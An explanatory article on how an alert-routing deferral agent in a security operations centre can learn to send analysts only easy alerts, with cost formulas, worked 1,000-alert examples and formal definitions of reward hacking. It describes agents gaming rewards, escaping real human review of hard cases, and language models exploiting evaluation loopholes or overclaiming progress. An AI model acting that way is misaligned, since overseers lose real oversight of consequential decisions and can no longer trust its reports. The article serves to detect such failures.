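# Selective deferral: when an alert-routing agent sends humans only the easy cases, and how to detect it

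## How alerts are split between a machine and a human reviewer

Selective deferral is a failure in which software that chooses cases for human review picks them for their effect on its own score instead of picking those where review would prevent the most harm. In a security team, analysts can end up confirming easy alerts while the machine decides the hard ones without human review.

Payment companies and social platforms commonly let a model decide on most purchases or posts and send the rest to people. A security operations centre (SOC), the team that monitors an organisation's computers and networks for attacks, splits its alerts the same way, mainly because it receives more than its staff can read.

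*From Hype to ROI* (Casoria, Araldo and colleagues, 2026), an economic model of language models in security work, found no standard benchmark for daily alert volume, only reports ranging from a few hundred to well over ten thousand. It uses 1,000 alerts a day as the baseline for a large enterprise and assumes that conventional automation closes all but 208. An analyst then needs 10 minutes for a low-severity alert, 30 for a medium one and 60 for a high one. These are the researchers' own estimates, which senior practitioners reviewed. The 208 alerts take about 69 hours of work a day, or between eight and nine full shifts. Reviewing all 1,000 this way would take about 227 hours. *SherAgent* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026) puts the time for one high-severity alert at a large internet company at 10 to 20 minutes. That is well below the economic model's 60 minutes, though the 60 minutes include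 writing up the case.

Survey figures support the same conclusion but need more caution. TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026) reports a Ponemon Institute survey in which the average organisation generated 4,330 alerts a day, had seven people to manage them and investigated 37%. Crogl, which sells AI for security operations, commissioned the survey. At those rates, each person would investigate some 230 alerts a day, spending roughly two minutes on each in an eight-hour shift, so "investigated" must often mean only a quick look. Still, the 2025 survey by SANS, a security-training organisation, also found that nearly half of all alerts go uninvestigated. A large share of alerts never reaches a person, and it is unclear who or what selects the ones that do. AI tools are already common in this work. Crowley, writing on the 2026 SANS survey, reports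 that 79% of SOCs use AI or machine learning, but only 36% have built it into a defined workflow.

### One alert from detector to verdict

Suppose a laptop in an accounts department starts sending data to an unfamiliar address at two in the morning. A detector raises an alert. The detector might be a network intrusion detection system, a monitor on the laptop or a rule in the platform that collects the organisation's logs. The first log entry holds the raw features of the event, such as the time, addresses and length of the connection.

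Security teams tend to set detectors to miss as few attacks as possible, and real attacks are rare, so most alerts are harmless. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements from a single large SOC, where only about 0.01% of daily alerts traced back to a true attack.

The alert goes next to the predictor, the model that gives each alert a verdict or priority. *Adaptive alert prioritisation in security operations centres via learning to defer* (Jalalvand, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that illustrates the remaining steps. Its predictor combines four classifiers and assigns one of five priorities: critical, high, medium, low or normal. Suppose it rates the laptop alert medium. The log now holds the predicted priority next to the features.

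The system then looks for the alert in a store of alerts that analysts have already checked. If it finds a match, the stored priority overrides the predictor's and becomes final. The laptop alert is new, so it passes to the deferral agent, the model or rule that decides for each alert whether to keep the predictor's priority or leave the decision to a human. If the agent accepts the predictor's priority, "medium" becomes final and nobody reviews the alert. If it defers, the alert joins an analyst's queue. The system logs the choice either way.

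The analyst who opens a deferred alert is usually junior. Casoria and colleagues describe a first tier of analysts who have up to two years' experience and follow written playbooks, and two higher tiers who take the cases that need judgement or specialist knowledge. Our analyst investigates the connection and either confirms the medium priority or changes it, for example to critical. The analyst's answer becomes the final priority, and the system adds it to the log and to the store of checked alerts.

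An accepted alert's final priority is copied from the prediction. There is no independent judgement to compare the prediction with, so the log cannot be used to check whether the predictor was right.

The analyst's time limits how many alerts the machine can defer. For their simulation, Jalalvand and colleagues assume an average of 400 alerts an hour, one analyst with 48 minutes of review time in each hour, and review times ranging from 1 minute for a normal alert to 4.5 minutes for a critical one. These review times are optimistic compared with the 10 to 20 minutes that Li and colleagues give for a high-severity alert. Even so, the analyst could review at most 48 of the 400 alerts if all of them were normal, and at most ten if all of them were critical.

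### Two rules for handing a case over

Under the older rule, confidence-based rejection, the machine keeps the cases it is sure of and hands over the others. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, trace the study of this rule to C. K. Chow's 1970 work. The designer sets a fixed penalty for handing over a case, and the model keeps a case only when its expected penalty for error is lower. If the penalty is 1 for an error and 0.1 for a handover, the model keeps any case it is more than 90% sure of. One of the comparison systems in Jalalvand and colleagues' experiments works like this, accepting a priority when at least three of the four classifiers agree and deferring otherwise.

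The confidence rule does not depend on how accurate the human is. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, saw this as its main weakness and proposed learning to defer, which trains a system to hand over the cases in which a human is expected to do better by enough to justify the review. In their example, a model that screens for melanoma is poor at recognising a form of the cancer without pigment, so a confidence rule sends such cases to the doctor. If the doctor is even worse at recognising it, the patient is better off with the model's uncertain answer. But where the doctor knows a disease well, the model should hand over cases even when it is fairly confident.

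The rule follows from comparing two costs. For a given alert, let *e* be the probability that the predictor's verdict is wrong and *h* the probability that the human's verdict would be wrong. Let *C* be the cost of an error and *c* the cost of a review. Then:

- accepting the alert costs *eC* on average;
- deferring it costs *hC + c*, because the human may also err and somebody has to pay for the review.

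Deferring is cheaper when *eC* > *hC + c*, which rearranges to

*C*(*e* − *h*) > *c*.

The difference *e* − *h* is how much a review reduces the chance of error, and multiplying it by *C* gives the expected saving in money. If the human is no better than the predictor, this saving is zero or negative, so a review isn't justified however high the stakes. If the human is better, the advantage needed to justify a review is *c*/*C*, which is small when an error would be expensive.

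The laptop alert is an example. Casoria and colleagues divide the 30 minutes for a medium alert evenly between a first-tier and a second-tier analyst. These analysts cost an American employer about $59 and $78 an hour, so *c* is about $34. The other values are invented: an error costs $1,000, the predictor is wrong with probability 0.20, and the analyst is wrong with probability 0.05. Accepting costs $200 on average. Deferring costs $84, which is $50 for the analyst's possible error plus $34 for the review, so the agent should defer.

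A second alert concerns a heavily scrambled script that hardly anyone could read. The predictor is wrong with probability 0.40 and the analyst with probability 0.38, and the costs are the same as before. Accepting the predictor's verdict costs $400 and deferring to the analyst costs $414, so the predictor's verdict should stand, even though it is twice as likely to be wrong as the verdict on the laptop. A confidence rule that defers every alert with an error probability above 0.30 gets both alerts wrong, because it sends the script to the analyst and leaves the laptop with the predictor.

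Using a single cost *C* for both kinds of error is a simplification, since a missed intrusion usually costs far more than a needless investigation. To account for the difference, the expected cost of the predictor's mistakes replaces *eC* and the expected cost of the human's mistakes replaces *hC*, but the comparison is otherwise the same.

Both founding papers contain a version of this rule. Madras and colleagues train the system on its total loss, which counts the predictor's loss on the cases it keeps and the human's loss on the others, plus a fixed penalty for each deferral that corresponds to *c*. They also prove that learning to defer reduces to confidence-based rejection when the human's loss is the same on every case. If *h*, *C* and *c* are all constant, the system defers when *e* exceeds *h* + *c*/*C*, which is a cutoff on the predictor's confidence. This explains a confusing label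 in the security literature. Jalalvand and colleagues call their three-out-of-four comparison system "learning to defer" because their simulated analyst has a constant error rate. In a real SOC, where analysts are good at some alerts and bad at others, the two rules defer different alerts.

Mozannar and Sontag showed that when every error costs the same and reviews are free, the best policy is to defer whenever the expert is at least as likely as the classifier to be right. This is the rule above with *C* = 1 and *c* = 0, except that ties go to the expert. They also allow for a review cost that varies from case to case.

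Their larger contribution was a way to train a model to follow the ideal rule. Nobody observes *e* or *h* directly, and Mozannar and Sontag show by example that training the predictor alone, estimating the human's accuracy separately and comparing the two can fail. In their example, a simple predictor that has to fit every case fits none of them well, but it can fit the rest if it leaves one group to the human, who handles that group perfectly. They therefore treat "defer" as one more answer the network can give, and train everything together with a loss function that they prove the ideal rule minimizes.

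### Why the deferral step may learn by reinforcement

Training of this kind requires knowing what the human would have decided on every case in the training data. Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making*, point out that working teams rarely have such data. In their example from online fraud, analysts review only the roughly 5% of purchases on which the model was least confident, so their decisions are a poor guide to the other 95%.

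The rule *C*(*e* − *h*) > *c* applies to each alert separately, so on a bad night it could send 300 alerts to an analyst with time to review 40. If reviews take equally long, it makes sense to rank the alerts by *C*(*e* − *h*) and defer from the top until the analyst's time runs out. This has the same effect as raising *c* until the queue fits. The laptop alert scores $150, so it stays with the predictor on any night when higher-scoring alerts fill the queue.

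Both *e* and *h* also drift over time, because attackers alter their methods, partly in response to the defences, and analysts gain experience. A deferral rule that stays fixed after training can't adjust to these changes. Jalalvand and colleagues add that such a rule may keep deferring similar alerts however often the analyst has dealt with them.

Leitão and colleagues suggested reinforcement learning as a promising way round the missing data, because it is a method for learning from partial feedback that arrives over time. Jalalvand and colleagues built their deferral agent on it. The basic terms are few:

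- The *state* is the information available to the agent when it decides. In this system it includes the predictor's priority and several comparisons between the new alert and the alerts that analysts have already checked.
- An *action* is one of the choices open to the agent, in this case to accept or to defer.
- The *reward* is a number that the agent receives after an action, according to a formula that the designer writes.
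- A *policy* is the rule that maps each state to an action, and training adjusts it to increase the total reward over time.

Later rewards usually count for less than immediate ones. Jalalvand and colleagues use a discount factor of 0.70, so a reward one step ahead has 70% of the weight of an immediate one. Their agent also explores, which means it sometimes picks an action at random to find out what follows. It does this 75% of the time at first and less often as training goes on.

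In reinforcement learning, the designer chooses the reward. If the reward were the negative of each decision's actual loss, counting both errors and reviews, and the state contained enough information to estimate *e* and *h*, the best policy would be the learning-to-defer rule, adjusted for capacity. But computing that reward requires someone to find out whether the predictor was wrong on the alerts the agent accepted. Jalalvand and colleagues' formula uses only the analyst's answers on deferred alerts and gives every accepted alert a reward of zero.

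## What counts as easy, and when a deferral policy is degenerate

If a reward leaves out accepted alerts, as Jalalvand and colleagues' does, analysts may end up with a queue of easy alerts. Whether that is a bad sign depends on who the alerts are easy for.

*The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019) showed how much this can vary from case to case. The study used photographs of the back of the eye, which doctors grade for diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina. Doctors made errors on about 5.5% of cases and an algorithm on about 4%, so a comparison of averages favours automating everything. But the algorithm made no errors on roughly 40% of the photographs, and its error rate on a small group was far above its average. Leaving a well-chosen share of the cases to doctors cut the overall error rate to about 3.5%. Part of the gain came from giving doctors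 the cases that the algorithm handled badly. The rest came from automating the other cases, which freed enough time for several doctors to look at each remaining photograph.

Raghu and colleagues in effect rank cases by *e* − *h*, the machine's chance of error minus the human's. *Differentiable Learning Under Triage* (2021) shows that, for any given predictor and any fixed share of human decisions, the best policy is to send humans the cases where this difference is above a cutoff. Who should decide an alert therefore depends on how hard it is for both the machine and the human. There are four kinds of alert to consider, illustrated here with invented examples.

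| Kind of alert | Example | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|
| Easy for both | A nightly backup sets off a rule about large transfers | The machine, because a review adds nothing |
| Hard for the machine only | An employee logs in from a new country, and one phone call confirms that she is travelling | The human |
| Hard for the human only | Malware contacts its operator at slightly irregular intervals, hidden among 100,000 other connections | The machine |
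| Hard for both | A heavily scrambled script | The machine, unless a specialist or more time would help |

An analyst can close an alert about a login from abroad in two minutes with a phone call and is almost always right, so anyone looking at the queue would call the alert easy. But a predictor with no access to travel plans might be wrong half the time, and a good deferral agent should send the analyst every such alert. A queue that analysts find easy can therefore come from either excellent or useless deferral. Telling which requires knowing how often the predictor would have been wrong on the same alerts.

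### A worked example with 1,000 alerts

Suppose a SOC receives 1,000 alerts, of which 900 are easy for both the machine and the analyst. Each gets 1% of these wrong, and the analyst needs one minute to review each alert. The other 100 are hard. The machine gets 30% of them wrong, while the analyst gets 10% wrong and needs ten minutes for each. The agent must defer exactly 100 alerts to the analyst.

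With no human review, the machine makes 9 errors on the easy alerts and 30 on the hard ones, 39 in all. The choice of which 100 to defer changes this as follows:

- If the agent defers the hard alerts, the machine makes 9 errors on the easy ones and the analysts make 10 on the hard ones. That leaves 19.
- If it defers at random, analysts receive about 90 easy alerts and 10 hard ones. The easy alerts still produce 9 errors, whoever decides them. Analysts make 1 error on their 10 hard alerts and the machine makes 27 on the other 90, which leaves 37.
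- If it defers only easy alerts, the analysts are no better than the machine on the ones they see, and the machine still makes 30 errors on the hard ones. That leaves 39, as many as with no human at all.

| Policy | Errors left | Accuracy on reviewed alerts | Review minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 39 | none reviewed | 0 |
| Defer 100 easy alerts | 39 | 99% | 100 |
| Defer 100 at random | 37 | 98.1% | 190 |
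| Defer 100 hard alerts | 19 | 90% | 1,000 |

A manager can read accuracy and review time from the log, but ranking the three deferral policies by either measure puts them in exactly the wrong order. The easy-only policy looks the most accurate and takes a tenth of the review time of the hard-only policy, even though its reviews prevent nothing.

The hard-only policy takes 900 more minutes and prevents 20 more errors, or 45 minutes per error. Casoria and colleagues give a rate of $59 an hour for a first-tier analyst, so preventing each additional error costs about $44. The extra work is worthwhile if an error costs more than this, as a missed intrusion surely does.

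The human and the model do equally well on the easy alerts. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) states the deferral rule so that such ties go to the model, whereas Mozannar and Sontag's version sends them to the expert. If reviews were free and unlimited, this difference wouldn't matter, because both versions leave 19 errors. But when the queue holds only 100 alerts, each easy alert sent to the expert displaces a hard one, whose review would have prevented 0.2 errors on average.

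Picking the best 100 alerts is simple here because there are only two groups, and one of them fills the queue exactly. *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems* (Charusaie and Samadi, 2024) proves that finding the best fixed rule under a review budget is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every large instance quickly. If the rule must treat identical alerts the same way, filling the budget is like packing a bag with items of different sizes. This difficulty disappears if the system can randomly defer some alerts of the same kind and accept the rest. An agent that defers one alert and accepts an identical one therefore isn't necessarily malfunctioning.

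### A definition, and four cases that test it

The harm that a policy's reviews prevent is the sum of the expected saving *C*(*e* − *h*) over all deferred alerts. A policy is *degenerate* if it scores well on its reward but its reviews prevent no more harm than the same number of random reviews would. In the example, 100 random reviews prevent 2 errors, the hard-only policy prevents 20 and the easy-only policy prevents none. If the reward is accuracy on reviewed alerts, the easy-only policy gets the best possible score and is degenerate.

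The easy-only policy also fails when compared with random review on equal analyst time. It uses less time, but 100 minutes is enough for about 53 random reviews, which would prevent one error.

Passing this test means only that the agent chooses alerts better than chance. An agent that defers 89 easy alerts and 11 hard ones prevents 2.2 errors and passes, though it leaves almost twice as many errors as the best policy.

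The definition of a degenerate policy should apply only when the agent defers some alerts and accepts others, because it tests which alerts the agent picks. An agent that defers none of the 1,000 alerts prevents no harm, and one that defers all of them prevents 20 errors. Reviewing the same number of alerts at random gives the same result in both cases, so the definition, read literally, would call both policies degenerate whenever their reward is high. But never deferring is correct if the analysts are no better than the predictor, and always deferring can be correct if reviews take little time and errors are disastrous.

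Whether the agent defers the right number of alerts is a separate question of how much time the deferrals take. Always deferring leaves 19 errors, the same as the hard-only policy, but takes 1,900 minutes instead of 1,000. The share of alerts deferred isn't enough to judge this either. *READY or Not* (2026), which proposes a way of qualifying AI agents for use in companies, also notes that a deferral rate doesn't measure what happens to the cases after the handover.

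**Handing over too late.** Suppose the agent defers the 100 hard alerts, but only after the attacker has copied the data and left. The analysts still get 90 of them right, so the final record still has 19 errors. But their reviews prevent no harm, while random reviews done on time would have prevented some. This policy is degenerate if the reward is based on correct final verdicts, though a definition based on counting errors would not classify it as degenerate.

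A policy that leaves many errors unseen is not necessarily degenerate, because humans may do no better on those cases. If the example also included 100 scrambled scripts, on which the machine and the analyst both err 40% of the time, an agent that kept the scripts and deferred the original 100 hard alerts would still prevent 20 errors. Reviewing 100 random alerts from the enlarged pool would prevent 1.8. The policy therefore passes easily, even though 40 of the verdicts it accepts on the scripts are wrong.

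Some alerts that look hard for both the analyst and the predictor may still be solvable. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) constructs an example in which the human and the machine each see one of two features, and the answer depends on both. Choosing between their separate verdicts then does worse than combining the features. Before a SOC gives up on the scripts, it should measure analysts' error rate when they can also see the predictor's evidence, and use that rate for *h*.

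### The formal definition of reward hacking

Researchers call it reward hacking when a higher score goes with a worse result. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave what they describe as the first formal definition in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. The conference version is titled *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, and the two terms mean the same here.

Let *J*₁(π) be the total reward that a policy π can expect under one reward function, and *J*₂(π) the total under another. The two functions are *hackable*, for a given environment and set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

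*J*₁(π) < *J*₁(π′) and *J*₂(π) > *J*₂(π′).

In other words, the two functions rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. If no such pair exists, they are unhackable.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a cleaning robot whose owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at one point each. If the robot's reward counts only the attic and the bedroom, it is unhackable with respect to the owner's values, because a result the owner likes less never scores higher. If the reward counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer. In this example, leaving rooms out of the reward is safe only if the omitted rooms together are worth no more than any single room that remains.

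In the alert example, let the measured reward, or *proxy*, be one point for each reviewed alert with a correct final verdict, and let the true reward be minus one for every error, reviewed or not. Let π be the hard-only policy and π′ the easy-only policy. π scores 90 on the proxy and −19 on the true reward, while π′ scores 99 and −39. The proxy is hackable by this definition because π′ scores higher on the proxy but lower on the true reward.

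Almost every proxy reward is hackable. Skalse and colleagues prove that if an agent can choose its actions with any probabilities, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. This holds even among policies that score close to the maximum. With a finite list of policies, useful unhackable proxies always exist. But a deferral agent that can defer each kind of alert with any probability has infinitely many policies, so its reward will almost always be hackable.

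Calling a proxy reward "hackable" is therefore a weak claim. It means only that a bad trade is possible, and Skalse and colleagues say this is far from a guarantee that hacking will happen. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) credit Skalse and colleagues with the stronger claim that optimising the proxy strictly lowers the true reward. Skalse and colleagues introduce reward hacking informally in similar terms, but their formal definition requires only that the two rewards rank some pair of policies differently.

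*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) considers the formal definition too strict and proposes one closer to the test for degenerate policies. Under this definition, the proxy must correlate with the true reward when the agent follows a base policy, meaning some ordinary way of behaving. Reward hacking occurs if a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. In the paper's traffic simulation, average speed is a sensible proxy for short journeys as long as cars drive normally. A trained policy raised the average by blocking the motorway's on-ramps. Traffic on the main road then flowed freely, while the cars behind the blockage waited indefinitely.

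Random deferral can serve as the base policy for alerts. The correlation in the example is positive but weak, at about 0.08, because reviewed alerts contain fewer errors on average than accepted ones. Optimising the proxy with 100 deferrals leads to the easy-only policy, which leaves 39 errors, compared with 37 under random deferral. This is reward hacking as Laidlaw and colleagues define it. The main difference between the two definitions is that a degenerate policy can also match random deferral, whereas reward hacking requires a policy to do worse.

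Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) point out in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* that comparing a policy with the best possible one cannot separate harmful policies from imperfect ones. Their threshold for harm is the outcome with no agent deployed. In a SOC, that outcome depends on what the agent replaced. If nobody reviewed alerts before, the easy-only policy matches the baseline of 39 errors and only wastes 100 minutes. If a confidence rule already sent analysts the 100 hard alerts, the baseline is 19 errors and the agent adds 20. A SOC that had a working rule should compare the agent with that rule as well as with chance.

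### Gaming and honest failure

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) observes that reward hacking often consists of optimising the objective exactly as the designer wrote it. It distinguishes flawed rewards from flawed environments, though the two overlap. A reward for accuracy on reviewed alerts is flawed and needs to be replaced. An example of a flawed environment would be a ticketing system that closes unread alerts at midnight and records them as confirmed. An agent could then gain by deferring alerts at 11:55 p.m., and the remedy would be to repair the ticketing system.

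Poor deferral also has causes that involve no loophole. One is *underfitting*, where training fails to capture a pattern even in the training data. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, in *Post-hoc Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, found that standard deferral losses, including Mozannar and Sontag's, are prone to it once a review has a fixed cost. Let *c*₀ be that cost as a fraction of the cost of an error, *L* the number of possible verdicts, and *P*(*y*) the true probability of verdict *y*. For a case that the human gets wrong, the loss trains the network towards giving each verdict the score

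(*P*(*y*) + *c*₀) / (1 + *L* *c*₀).

Suppose the right verdict has probability 0.9, its nearest rival has 0.1, and the review penalty *c*₀ is 0.1. Without the penalty, the two scores would be 0.8 apart. With it, the gap shrinks to 0.53 for five priority levels and 0.07 for 100 possible verdicts. The right verdict still scores highest, so with unlimited data the network would learn the correct rule. With limited data, it can easily confuse two verdicts with such close scores. Narasimhan and colleagues demonstrated this on an image set with 100 classes, where accuracy fell even on the training images as the review penalty rose.

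Mozannar and Sontag's original loss avoids underfitting on cases that the human gets right but not on the others, where the machine most needs to be good. *When More Experts Hurt* (2026) argues that having several experts can make underfitting worse, and *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) notes that this can happen even if the extra experts are redundant. To remedy underfitting, Narasimhan and colleagues train the predictor without the cost of review and add that cost only when fitting the deferral step. Mozannar and Sontag's loss also lacks a guarantee of finding a perfect solution when the chosen type of model contains one, according to *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024).

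*Distribution shift* means that the alerts an agent receives in deployment no longer resemble those in training. For example, an agent may correctly learn to defer one group of alerts. Then an update enables the predictor to handle that group, while a change in attackers' methods makes another group hard. The agent keeps deferring the old group, so analysts see only easy alerts and the predictor decides the hard ones alone.

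A *wrongly stated cost* can do the same. The easy-only policy totals 39*C* + 100 minutes of analyst time, and the hard-only policy totals 19*C* + 1,000. If the designer sets *C*, the cost of an error, at 30 minutes, the totals are 1,270 and 1,570, and a perfectly trained agent picks the easy-only policy. This overlaps with gaming, since the stated and true costs rank the two policies in opposite orders, which is Skalse and colleagues' condition. The practical difference is that entering the right number fixes the problem here, whereas a reward that counts only reviewed alerts has no such number to correct.

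All of these faults can leave the same log, with 100 easy alerts, 99% accuracy and little review time. Telling them apart requires examining the training or changing something and observing the result. An agent that games its reward scores well on it, whereas an underfitted one does poorly even on its training data. If the fault is distribution shift, the policy should still work on old alerts. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, recommends reporting whether the behaviour persists once the loophole is closed. It also describes a reward-hacking test in which a language model exploited loopholes in 0.6% of cases and a version trained further by reinforcement learning did so in 13.9%. The result covers one model family under one protocol, but the same comparison would be useful for a deferral agent. If easy deferrals become more common as training raises the reward, gaming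 is the more likely explanation.

A gap between the measured score and real performance is weaker evidence. *SpecBench* (2026) gave coding agents of varying ability both visible and hidden tests. Nearly all did well on the visible tests, and the weaker models did much worse on the hidden ones. *SpecBench* calls this difference a reward hacking gap, but part of it may reflect weak programming.

A deferral policy can become degenerate without any intention to deceive. In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, a preliminary draft on a small pilot, Park and Choi (2026) had a language-model agent repeatedly revise a piece of work and judge its own changes. The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 rounds, but the measured result stayed the same or got worse in 56% of them. Park and Choi attribute this to a bias towards leniency in self-evaluation. A language model that defers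 only when it doubts itself could overlook hard alerts for the same reason.

Intent does not affect whether a policy is degenerate, because the definition depends only on the reward and the harm prevented, but it may affect the repair. If a small agent can only accept or defer, correcting the reward and retraining the agent removes the incentive to defer only easy cases. This may not be enough for a large language model. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that training on harmless-looking shortcuts can teach such a model to treat its evaluator as separate from the task, and that this habit can carry over to other tasks and survive later safety training. After closing one loophole, a SOC would still have to check such an agent for others.

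## How a reward tied to deferral can favour easy alerts

An agent that defers easy alerts and settles the hard ones unseen may simply have learned the policy that earns the most reward. The argument that this can happen has five premises:

1. The deferral agent chooses which alerts a human checks.
2. Its reward depends on the alerts that humans check, or on how many there are and how long they take.
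3. An error on an unchecked alert costs the agent nothing.
4. The contents of an alert give some indication of how hard it is.
5. Training finds whatever advantage these conditions offer.

Together, the premises imply only that the agent can raise its reward by choosing which alerts humans see. Its choice depends on the reward formula, and some formulas favour hard alerts.

### Objections to the premises

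Few agents fully control which alerts analysts check. The system of Jalalvand and colleagues sorts alerts by predicted priority before the agent handles them, and the analyst's time may run out before the agent reaches the end of the list. An alert that the predictor wrongly rates normal comes last, so it may go unreviewed whatever the agent has learned. The agent also explores by taking some actions at random. The share of random actions falls with each hourly step but is still about 7% at the end of the 12-week simulation. If half of them are deferrals, they still send the analyst about 3% of the alerts that the agent handles. These reviews can expose hard alerts that the agent would otherwise have accepted. But the agent learns from them only the reward for deferring such alerts, and if the formula makes that reward small, it will go on accepting them.

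The reward need not depend on human checks if the designer trains the agent on old alerts whose true answers are known. The two public datasets that Jalalvand and colleagues used have a correct label for every alert, so the reward in their simulation could cover accepted alerts. A working SOC would have only the analyst's answers. Training on labelled data is a good way to avoid the problem as long as the old alerts resemble the new ones. Once the agent starts to learn from live alerts, its reward depends on which alerts people check.

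A SOC could still penalise the agent for unchecked errors later, since missed attacks tend to come to light eventually, but the delay would weaken the penalty. With Jalalvand and colleagues' discount factor of 0.70, a penalty that arrives 20 steps after the decision has less than a thousandth of its original weight. Someone would also have to trace the breach back to one accepted alert among thousands.

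An agent compares the reward for accepting a verdict with the reward for deferring it, so if deferring a wrong verdict earns nine points, accepting it means giving up those nine points. This can have the same effect as a fine. The premise that the agent has no incentive to avoid unchecked errors therefore holds only when the chance of an error makes no difference to its choice between accepting and deferring.

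Hard alerts can be difficult to recognise, because attackers try to make their activity look routine and, as Jalalvand and colleagues point out, machine-learning models are often wrong with high confidence. If hard alerts look exactly like easy ones, no agent can pick out the easy ones, and its queue will be about as useful as a random one. But a good deferral agent also has to tell hard alerts from easy ones, so anyone who expects learning to defer to beat random review already assumes that errors are partly predictable. In Jalalvand and colleagues' system, the agent's state marks each feature of an alert that matches no previously checked alert, or that matches checked alerts of several different priorities. An agent could use these marks either to send humans the hard alerts or to avoid sending them.

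The last premise has the least direct support, which comes mostly from calculation and from what is known about how people respond to similar scores. As Skalse and colleagues stress, a hackable reward doesn't guarantee hacking, and a small network or a short training run may miss an exploit. But deferring easy alerts is an unusually simple exploit. The agent has two actions, exploration makes it try both, and ordinary learning raises its estimate of whichever action has earned more on similar alerts, so the agent doesn't need to plan or understand the scoring.

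### Four rewards applied to the same alerts

We can test particular formulas on the 1,000 alerts from the earlier example. On the 900 easy alerts, the machine and the analyst each err 1% of the time, and a review takes one minute. On the 100 hard alerts, the machine errs 30% of the time and the analyst 10%, and a review takes ten minutes.

Suppose first that the agent earns one point for each deferred alert that the analyst gets right and loses 0.05 points for each minute of review. Both parts look sensible, because a SOC wants correct verdicts and short queues. Deferring an easy alert earns 0.99 − 0.05 = 0.94 points on average, deferring a hard one earns 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40, and accepting earns nothing. If the queue holds exactly 100 alerts, the agent earns an average of 94 points by deferring easy ones, 88.6 by deferring at random and 40 by deferring hard ones.

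Without a limit on the queue, the agent would defer all 1,000 alerts, since each deferral earns something. A limit in minutes makes the bias worse than a limit in alerts, because deferring easy alerts earns 0.94 points a minute and deferring hard ones only 0.04. A higher time penalty also makes it worse. At 0.10 points a minute, deferring a hard alert loses 0.10 points while deferring an easy one still earns 0.89, so the agent would defer all 900 easy alerts and none of the hard ones, even with unlimited analysts. Removing the penalty narrows the gap to 0.99 points for an easy alert against 0.90 for a hard one, but doesn't close it. The underlying fault is that the formula leaves out *e*, the predictor's error probability, so the agent earns its point when the analyst is right even if the predictor would have been right too.

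A quota could also lead the agent to defer easy alerts. A manager worried about unsupervised software might require people to review at least a tenth of all alerts, while the agent still loses 0.05 points for each minute of their time. Deferring 100 easy alerts would meet the quota and lose the agent only 5 points, compared with 9.5 for random alerts and 50 for hard ones. With the review times that Jalalvand and colleagues assume, the agent would favour alerts that an analyst would rate normal, because these take the least time to review.

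Strictly, this reward favours quick alerts, some of which are well worth reviewing. The employee's login from abroad took two minutes to resolve, and the predictor was wrong half the time. The agent would still defer a one-minute alert about a nightly backup instead. Setting the quota in minutes removes the advantage of quick alerts, because any 1,000 minutes of review then counts the same. But the agent still has no reason to choose alerts where review would help.

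If each deferral reduces the agent's reward by a fixed amount, with no quota and no penalty for missed errors, the agent defers nothing and all 39 errors remain. A savings target can lead it to defer the easy alerts instead. Suppose analysts currently review all 1,000 alerts, which takes 1,900 minutes, and the agent is rewarded for halving that time. It can handle 95 hard alerts itself, which leaves 38 errors, or all the easy alerts and five hard ones, which leaves 20. Both options save 950 minutes and earn the same reward. If the manager also wants humans to review a large number of alerts, handling the hard ones itself becomes the better choice for the agent.

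The fourth reward comes from medicine, and in its original setting it is sound. Boominathan, Oberst and colleagues (2020), in *Treatment Policy Learning in Multiobjective Settings with Fully Observed Outcomes*, trained a system to choose antibiotics for urinary tract infections. A doctor has to prescribe days before the laboratory can report which drugs the bacteria resist. There are two first-line drugs and two broad-spectrum ones, which work more often but whose overuse breeds resistance. The reward for a prescription is *ω* if the drug works, plus 1 − *ω* if it is a first-line drug. The system can pick one of the four drugs or defer to the doctor, and deferring earns

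*r*(defer) = *r*(*a*) + *λ*,

where *a* is the drug that the doctor prescribed and *λ* is a bonus for leaving the decision alone.

In the deferral experiment, *ω* was 0.92 and *λ* ranged from 0 to 0.10. With this *ω*, a first-line drug that works scores 1, a broad-spectrum drug that works scores 0.92, and a drug that fails scores at most 0.08. If outcomes were certain, a bonus above 0.08 would stop the system from overruling a doctor merely for using a broad-spectrum drug unnecessarily. The system would still overrule a prescription that would fail if another drug would work.

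This reward is designed to send doctors the cases they handle well. Boominathan and colleagues describe deferral on simple cases as a goal, because doctors who receive too many computerised warnings start to ignore them. The design is safe because the laboratory had tested all 15,806 samples in the data against all four drugs. The results of the doctor's choice and the system's choice were therefore both known for every patient, and an error on a case that the system kept lowered its reward in full.

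The experiment suggests that the system did keep the right cases. As the share of deferred patients rose from 45% to 85%, its advantage over doctors on the remaining patients grew from 2.0 to 3.1 percentage points fewer ineffective prescriptions. Across all patients, though, the benefit shrank from 1.1 points (2.0 points on 55% of patients) to about 0.5 (3.1 points on 15%). A larger bonus therefore reduces interruptions but leads to more ineffective prescriptions.

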